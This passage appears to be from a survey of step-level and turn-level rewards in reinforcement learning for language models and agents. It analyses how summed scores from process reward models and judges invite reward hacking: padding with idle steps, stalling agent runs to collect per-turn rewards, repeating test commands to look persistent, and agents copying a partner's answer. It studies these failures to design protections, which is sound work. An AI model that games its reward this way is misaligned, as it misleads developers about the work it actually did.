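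The prover has to be a different model from the one in training. Setlur and colleagues show that if the model serves as its own prover, the update is exactly the same as with outcome rewards alone, because standard algorithms already calculate the model's own advantages.

A very strong prover is no better. One way to vary a prover's strength is to let it try a problem K times and keep the best attempt. If the model succeeds from a given point with probability Q, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ, the same formula as for hard labels.

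If a useful step raises the model's own chance of success from 0.2 to 0.3, then with K = 4 the prover's chance rises from 0.59 to 0.76. The step earns 0.17, more than the 0.10 it would earn from the model's own estimate. With K = 32, both of the prover's chances are above 0.999, so the step earns less than 0.001. A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere, so its chance barely changes either. In both cases the progress reward nearly disappears and only the reward for the answer remains. This failure is much safer than what happened when steps were rewarded by raw chances of success, where the model learned from a strong prover's scores to rephrase the question.

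Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers to predict progress and used them to train Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 6% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, although both soon became better at maths than it was. The gain came largely from exploration, because progress rewards can reinforce the good steps in a failed solution, whereas an outcome reward penalises all its steps equally.

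The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't fully cover this method. The update credits each step with its own progress but not with that of later steps, so the progress rewards don't cancel over the whole solution. If the prover and the model are good at different things, the extra reward can favour a step that suits the prover but not the model. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend a prover that clearly separates good steps from bad ones and whose assessments don't differ too much from the model's.

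They also dispute the idea that step rewards should punish every trivial or repetitive step. They argue that a model may need such steps to reach an answer, much as a person might copy out an equation before seeing what to do with it. A reward of zero for these steps allows this, whereas a penalty for repetition would discourage it.

The methods compare as follows when a model adds ten idle steps, which each score 0.9 but don't change the chance of success.

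| Method | What the ten steps add | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 9.0 | The model pads without limit |
| Clip, with η = 0.8 | 0 | Short answers avoid deductions |
| Delta | 0 to the total, but 0.9 to the rewards after the choice to idle | The model may delay finishing |
| Minimum | 0 or less | The model may write almost nothing |
| Progress under a prover | 0 | The reward vanishes if the prover is too strong or too weak |

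Gao and colleagues gained less than two points from their remedies, while Setlur and colleagues gained more than six. This doesn't show that rewarding progress is the better method, because the teams started from different models, and several of those Gao and colleagues used had already been trained extensively in maths. A direct test would apply all four remedies to the same model with the same PRM, and continue well past the point where the minimum failed.

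### Step scores in large training runs

Developers of the best-known reasoning models have mostly avoided these problems by not scoring steps. Cheng and colleagues note that the report on DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in 2025, lists PRMs among the methods the company tried without success. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek trained the model on whether its final answers to maths problems were correct and gave every token in a solution the same credit. This is the bandit formulation, in which padding by itself adds no reward.

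The drawback is that a very long text gets only one score. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. If it makes one mistake near the end, training discourages all the good reasoning before it. Setlur and colleagues needed fewer training samples with step scores, which suggests how much a developer might gain from step scores that worked. However, the largest model they trained by reinforcement learning had 9 billion parameters, and neither of the other two teams trained one above 7 billion.

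Gao and colleagues mention that Qwen2.5-Math's developers used a learned reward model in reinforcement learning. It scored each solution only once, at the end, so there was no sum of step scores for the model being trained to inflate.

The survey by Liu and colleagues finds that outcome rewards can outperform process reward models (PRMs) in reinforcement learning, and that PRMs may suffer from severe reward hacking. It suggests this is because the scores are noisy, perhaps from too few step labels. Noise probably contributed to the high scores for "Happy Birthday". But more labels would not have fixed the problem with adding up scores, since even an accurate forecaster gives a positive score to a step that makes no progress, so each such step still raises the total.

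Research on step-level training has nevertheless continued. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose ways to divide credit for a result among parts of a model's output. Some estimate the value of single tokens by sampling continuations. Others use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among those who contributed to it. If the credits for all the steps must add up to the reward for the answer, a step added as padding can take a share from other steps but can't increase the total.

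Zhang also sets out what it would take to measure a step's real effect. A researcher restores the situation just before the step, lets the model continue once with the step and once with a reference step in its place, and compares the results on average:

effect = E[reward with the step − reward with the reference step]

Whether an idle step looks useful depends on the step it is compared with. It has no effect if the model would otherwise have written another idle step, but it looks better than a step that usually introduces a mistake. A developer who uses poor steps for comparison could therefore end up rewarding padding again.

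By this standard, scores from PRMs and model judges are only stand-ins for a step's effect unless someone has checked them against what happens when the model continues. Even that check can be noisy. Zhang cites a 2026 finding by Matteson that feeding the same text back into a model doesn't always reproduce the state it was in when it wrote that text. Two estimates for the same point in a solution can therefore differ, so Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure the noise before trusting small differences between steps.

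## Whether training over many turns brings reward loops back

Developers of reasoning models have mostly avoided reward loops by giving each complete solution a single score. This works less well for agents, which search, run code or question a user over many turns. Zhang says typical agent runs take 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64. With one score at the end, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. So many developers have started to score individual turns, and loops can return if they add those scores up.

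### What a loop over turns requires

A model can profit from stalling if all of these hold:

- The developer adds up scores over turns, with little discounting.
- Some behaviour that the model can repeat earns a positive score.
- The model can prolong the episode.
- The rater doesn't notice that it has already given credit for the same progress.

Suppose a model judge gives 0.3 for each turn that seems to advance the task and 1 for the turn that finishes it. The developer limits each run to 20 turns. The model being trained does useful work on the first three turns. On turn 4 it can either finish or start to stall, for example by rereading a file and announcing what it will do next.

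| Discount factor | Stall until turn 20 | Finish on turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| γ = 0.9 | 2.64 | 1.54 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

On turn 4, finishing earns a reward of 1, while stalling once and then finishing earns 0.3 + γ. Stalling therefore earns more whenever γ is above 0.7. At γ = 1, the best plan is to stall through turn 19 and finish on turn 20, for a total of 6.7.

The incentive to never finish grows with the turn limit. Without discounting, never finishing earns more reward than finishing on turn 4 only if the limit is at least seven turns. With a limit of 64 turns, a model that never finished would earn a total reward of 19.2. Short test conversations may therefore miss a problem that appears in long agent runs.

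### Training on whole conversations

The best-known methods for training over a conversation don't add up scores from individual turns. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses a rater that compares two complete conversations. The model receives one reward at the end, the probability that the rater prefers its conversation. This can't exceed 1, so extra turns add no reward by themselves.

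The team avoided comparisons of single turns because they thought these could lead to "destructive biases". For example, a seller's very high asking price may look like a mistake but be part of a good bargaining strategy, and a rater can't tell which it is until the conversation is over.

They tested their approach by training a model to teach a simulated student. For comparison, they trained other models on ratings of single replies, asking the rater for anticipatory credit by having it judge each reply by its effect on the whole conversation. With the larger of two models, which had 3 billion parameters, a judge preferred the results of training on whole conversations to those of training on single replies by 82% to 18%. Their method, MTPO-τ, beat single-reply training by 95% to 5%. With the smaller model, training on whole conversations won 55% of comparisons against single-reply training,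 and MTPO-τ won 72%.

These results suggest that the rater predicted the effects of single replies poorly. They don't show that poor predictions cause reward loops, because the models trained on single replies treated each turn as a separate problem. The judge, Gemini Ultra, also supplied the preferences used in training, so the win rates measure how well each model learned its preferences.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, also scored only finished conversations, but their method, REFUEL, estimates how much each reply affected the result. It stops a conversation at some point s and has the model write two replies, y and y′. Both versions then continue to the end with a simulated user. On average,

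score(end after y) − score(end after y′) = Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′)

where Q is the final score to expect after a reply if the model carries on as it does now. Both versions share the same beginning, so the prospects at that point cancel. A reply gets no credit because the conversation was already going well.

REFUEL also removed the opportunity to stall, because the researchers set the length of each conversation, from one to five turns, before it began. Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers often fix the length of a task partly because learned rewards can work badly when the length varies.

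GPT-4 compared the trained model's replies with those of the original model. After one round of REFUEL, the trained model won 54.6% of comparisons at turn 1 and 59.4% at turn 5. Its average over all five turns was 56.3%, compared with 54.2% for the best method that trained only on the last turn. With 500 test conversations, this 2.1-point gap could be due to chance, but the advantage in later turns fits the method's purpose.

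### Forecasts from simulated conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by estimating its later effects. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average score of the conversations that result:

reward for a reply = E[task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score]

The task score measures the quality of the final document, program or answer. A model judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. λ sets the penalty for each token the user reads or writes.

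This reward estimates how the conversation will turn out, not how much the latest reply changed its prospects. If a developer added it up over turns, a reply that contributed nothing to a promising conversation would earn credit for the same prospects again. One of the team's main versions, trained with online DPO, avoids this by learning from pairs of replies to the same conversation, so the shared prospects cancel as they do in REFUEL.

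In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply provides code immediately, based on assumptions the user later has to correct. Another asks how the user wants the function to work. A judge that rated only how helpful each reply was by itself preferred the code because it looked more complete. The reward from simulated conversations strongly favoured the question, so in this case looking ahead corrected the judge's preference for apparent progress.

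A model trained this way might still stall by asking questions, since the engagement score can reward interaction and the token penalty stops growing once it reaches 1. But the average conversation on maths problems got shorter, falling from 3,400 tokens to 2,370. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, those using CollabLLM spent 10.4% less time than those using the original model.

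The model asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 28% of unambiguous questions, compared with 10% for the original model. One participant in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given. The extra questions are a drawback of the training, but they don't look like a reward loop, because the model used fewer tokens overall.

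### Conversations with a score for every turn

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested training in which a reward model scores every reply. The language model conversed with a simulated user, and its reward for each conversation was the mean of the reply scores. It exploited the same patterns as in single-turn training, such as often beginning replies with "Okay".

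The reward model was given the earlier replies, so it had the information to detect repetition, yet it remained easy to exploit. This matters for loops because a rater given the whole conversation may still reward the same thing twice. But the experiment didn't test whether a model will prolong a conversation for reward, because taking the mean removes most of the incentive to do so.

Other conversational systems do allow rewards to be summed across turns. *UserRL* (2025) provides training environments that score each turn, and one of its options credits a turn with the discounted sum of later rewards. The 20-turn example uses the same arrangement, but a model can gain reward by stalling only if the environment also gives positive scores for behaviour the model can repeat.

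Developers can try to detect such behaviour and withhold the reward. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) describes a sales agent that earns a reward for the length of each reply, but only if the reply passes a check for repetition or copying a template. Replies that fail the check get a penalty instead.

The check compares a reply with only the previous three turns, so an agent could pass by rotating through a longer series of stock replies. Under the published formula, a reply also needs to pass only one of the two tests, so a repetitive reply would earn the reward as long as it didn't resemble a template too closely.

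*Dialogue Telemetry* (2026) instead gives an information-gathering agent an index of how far its conversation has stalled, and adds a shaping reward based on stalling. Over conversations of up to 25 turns, this agent gathered more information and repeated itself less than a baseline agent. But the baseline lacked both the index and the shaping reward, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

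### Paying agents for activity

Some developers reward an agent for using tools at all, to encourage it to work over several turns. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 1 for success and −1 for failure, and adds

tool reward = min(1, 0.1 × number of turns with a valid tool call)

The cap is meant to stop the model from repeating meaningless calls, but it only limits the problem. A success after three calls earns a reward of 1.3, and adding seven useless calls would raise that to 2.0. But a failed run with ten calls earns 0, so abandoning the task never earns a higher reward than completing it.

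*PARL-MT* (2025) trains agents that call functions during a conversation, with a reward for each action:

reward = a (correct format) + b (valid function call) + c (task completed) − λ (cost of acting)

Each of the first three terms applies only if the action meets its condition. A valid but useless call therefore earns a + b − λ every time, which is not a change in potential. If a and b were each 0.1 and λ were 0.05, every useless call would earn 0.15. If λ were 0.25, it would lose 0.05. Whether the agent can gain reward from a loop therefore depends entirely on the weights.

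A model judge can reward activity without its developers intending it. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a judge that checks whether a programming agent has made repeated attempts to fix and retry its work. The agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times, because pointless repetition looks much like persistence.

To counter this, *Lean4AgenticRL* adds a second score for each step, which is −1 if automatic checks find a forbidden pattern, such as consecutive repetition or a command that does nothing, and 0 otherwise. Since this score is never positive, the agent can't accumulate reward from it. However, the checks cover only the listed patterns, so an agent may find another way to stall.

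### Process reward models for agents

When a process reward model (PRM) scores an agent's turns, it again matters whether each score describes the agent's current position or a change in it. Liu and colleagues list one method that scores steps by their promise and their progress. An idle turn can earn the promise score again because promise describes a position, but it should earn nothing for progress, which describes a change. Liu and colleagues also describe StepTool, which rewards successful tool calls. If a call counts as successful whenever the tool runs properly, an agent can also earn this reward repeatedly by making more calls.

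*PGPO* (2026) uses differences in potential alongside a reward for the final result. It discounts returns by one factor, η, and the potential by another, γ. The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy holds only if the two are equal. With γ at 1 and η below 1, the model would earn a small net gain each time the potential rose and fell back. The same happens when a developer leaves the discount factor out of the shaping formula.

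### Paying for information

When a question has a known answer, a developer can measure how much each turn helps by checking how probable the answer has become. *A²TGPO* (2026) builds on an earlier method, IGPO, which does this with the model in training:

gain at turn t = p(answer after turn t) − p(answer before turn t)

The last turn receives the outcome reward instead. If the first of three searches raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the second leaves it there and the third raises it to 0.8, their rewards are 0.3, 0 and 0.3. Each of these rewards is a change in potential, so a search that finds nothing new gets no reward, and the gains can't add up to more than 1.

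*CIGPO* (2026) measures the change in log probability with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure doesn't shift during training. The gains still cancel around a loop, but they can be much larger. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 earns ln 50, or about 3.9, while the final answer can score at most 1. Before any rescaling, gathering evidence could earn more than answering well. *CIGPO* doesn't add discounted rewards from later turns, so a turn gets no extra credit for making later gains possible.

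*InfoPO* (2026) also rewards information, but not through a change in potential. It looks at the agent's next action and compares how probable that action is with and without the latest observation:

gain = average of log p(next action, with the observation) − log p(next action, without it)

Each turn's gain comes from a new comparison, so the gains don't cancel over a run. An agent could ask a user for an irrelevant detail, quote the answer in its next message, and repeat. It would earn a gain each time because the message would be much more probable with the answer than without it. *InfoPO* found that large gains were concentrated on turns relevant to the task, so this loop remains a prediction.

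*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains models to draw information out of a user. It gives each question an immediate reward based on how many new pieces of information it elicits:

immediate reward = α × min(new pieces, cap)

Without the cap, this would be a change in potential, since each new piece counts only once. The cap creates an incentive to spread the same pieces over more questions. With a cap of 3, one question that elicits six pieces earns 3α, while two questions that elicit three pieces each earn 6α in total.

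The full reward also includes an estimate of what will follow the question. A question that elicits nothing gets the average estimate for the questions tried at that point, minus a penalty λ. This is below the reward for the average alternative, so training that compares questions at the same point should discourage it. But the reward can still be positive, so if rewards are added up over turns, asking useless questions could raise the total.

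### Evidence of stalling and repetition

Direct evidence that agents stall to collect rewards is scarce. *FrameThinker* (2025) is a model that answers questions about long videos by requesting frames over several turns. Its developers rewarded it for taking actions, which could have encouraged it to take more than it needed.

However, training remained stable. The number of actions fell at first, recovered and then settled, while accuracy rose until about step 1,100. The developers attribute the early fall to penalties for wrong or unnecessary actions. A module checks whether each action follows from the model's earlier work and gives the run zero reward if it doesn't. In one case, the model located an event at frame 815 but then asked for frames 565 to 645, so the module ended the run. Rewarding actions therefore doesn't always produce padding, at least when a separate check can remove the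 reward.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. When the researchers added a PRM score at each turn, training collapsed after only 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, but they don't show the agents padding or repeating their turns. Their formula is also ambiguous because it adds the score to a symbol that elsewhere stands for the ratio between the new and old models' probabilities, not for a reward. The collapse is a reason to be cautious about using PRM scores in training, but it is weak evidence of a reward loop.

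Agents repeat themselves even when they aren't rewarded for it. *DeLoop* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, proposed a tool call it had already made in 69.8% of tasks on one benchmark. When a program blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result, the model still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks. Training the model to avoid exact repeats, without using rewards or step labels, reduced the figure to 13.6%.

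Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, offer an explanation for repetition that doesn't involve reward. Language models are good at following examples in their prompts, and an agent's own earlier replies can act as examples. The team found that models pay strong attention to their previous replies, which is associated with imitating them. When the situation is the same, a longer history makes the imitation stronger. A long run may therefore become repetitive even if repetition isn't rewarded.

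Removing turn scores also doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) reports that research agents rewarded for correct format and correct answers can fall into narrow or repetitive patterns of tool use. They meet the formal requirements for calling tools, but their reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. *DeLoop* also cites an earlier work, RAGEN, which showed that reinforcement learning over many turns can trap agents in repetitive reasoning.

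To identify a reward loop, a developer would need to see repetition and the reward it earns increase together during training, and then see repetition decrease when repeated turns are no longer rewarded. None of these studies shows both changes. The loops that *InfoPO*, *PARL-MT* and summed conversation scores might allow are predictions from their formulas.

The few studies that could have found new loops in conversation didn't. CollabLLM's conversations became shorter, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* found the same exploits over many turns as in single replies. But neither study added up the raw scores for each turn in a conversation the model could freely prolong. Researchers may also have missed loops elsewhere, since *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that evaluation still centres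 on whether a run succeeds. By that measure, an agent that stalls for 16 turns and then finishes would count as a success.

### How the protections compare

The 20-turn example shows how different rewards affect the incentive to stall. In each run below, the model does the same useful work on its first three turns, and there is no discounting. In the row for changes, the judge's estimate of overall progress rises by 0.3 on each useful turn and then stays level.

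| What the developer pays for | Stall until turn 20 | Finish on turn 4 | Stall, then finish on turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn's score, added up | 6.0 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| The result only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes in progress, plus the result | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Every turn's score, minus 0.35 per turn | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| The mean score per turn | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Rewarding only the result is the simplest protection. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an agent decides when it has finished, and tests then check whether it has left its environment in the right state. *EPO* (2025) also gives no reward before the last turn, and uses γ = 1. Such an agent gets the same reward for finishing on turn 4 as on turn 20, so it has no incentive to stall or to hurry. It also learns slowly from long runs, because the result doesn't show which turns mattered.

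*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) tries to recover some of the missing information by giving a process reward only to failed runs, which ranks them by how close they came to success. Successful runs already meet all the judge's criteria, so rewarding their process too would count the same achievement twice. Without a process reward, a successful agent can't increase its reward by adding steps that look useful.

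Rewarding changes in the score also removes the reward for idle turns, but a run that never finishes keeps a reward of 0.9 unless the developer subtracts it at the end. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does not subtract it, so the rewards for the changes add up to a score for the final state.

An alternative that needs fewer resources is to reward each milestone only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed endings, while a one-time bonus can't accumulate. A one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. For example, the agent might take a detour to reach a milestone the task doesn't require.

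A per-turn penalty prevents stalling only if it is larger than the reward for an idle turn. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 would still leave a gain of 0.2 for each turn of stalling. A penalty that is too high can make giving up better than finishing. At 0.7 per turn, finishing on turn 4 would total −0.9, while giving up on the first turn would lose at most 0.7. The right penalty therefore depends on how much reward the judge gives and how many turns the task needs, and both may vary between tasks.

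Taking the mean avoids having to set a penalty, but it can favour short runs. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* found a related bias in a training method that divided each run's update by its number of turns. Other things being equal, a turn in a two-turn run then counts three times as much as a turn in a six-turn run. The researchers link this to "lazy" agents that leave the work to their partner. In one case, two agents had to work out how many ways the letters of "ELLIPSE" can be arranged. The reasoning agent wrote nothing on its first turn, then copied the planner's answer of 2,520, when the correct answer is 1,260. The researchers changed the method so that it no longer divides by the number of turns.

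The developer can also let each score affect only its own turn, as in MONA. On turn 4, the model would then score 1 for finishing or 0.3 for stalling, so it would finish. But it would learn to ask a useful question early on only if the rater recognised the question's value immediately.

REFUEL's comparisons avoid that limitation because they measure what follows each reply without rewarding prospects that both replies share. They require the developer to return to the same point and try something else. Gao, Zhan and colleagues note that this is easy with text because the model can read the same partial conversation again. It is harder for an agent that has changed files or sent a message. Zhang warns that giving a model the same text doesn't restore the outside environment, so two attempts that appear to start from the same point may not be comparable.
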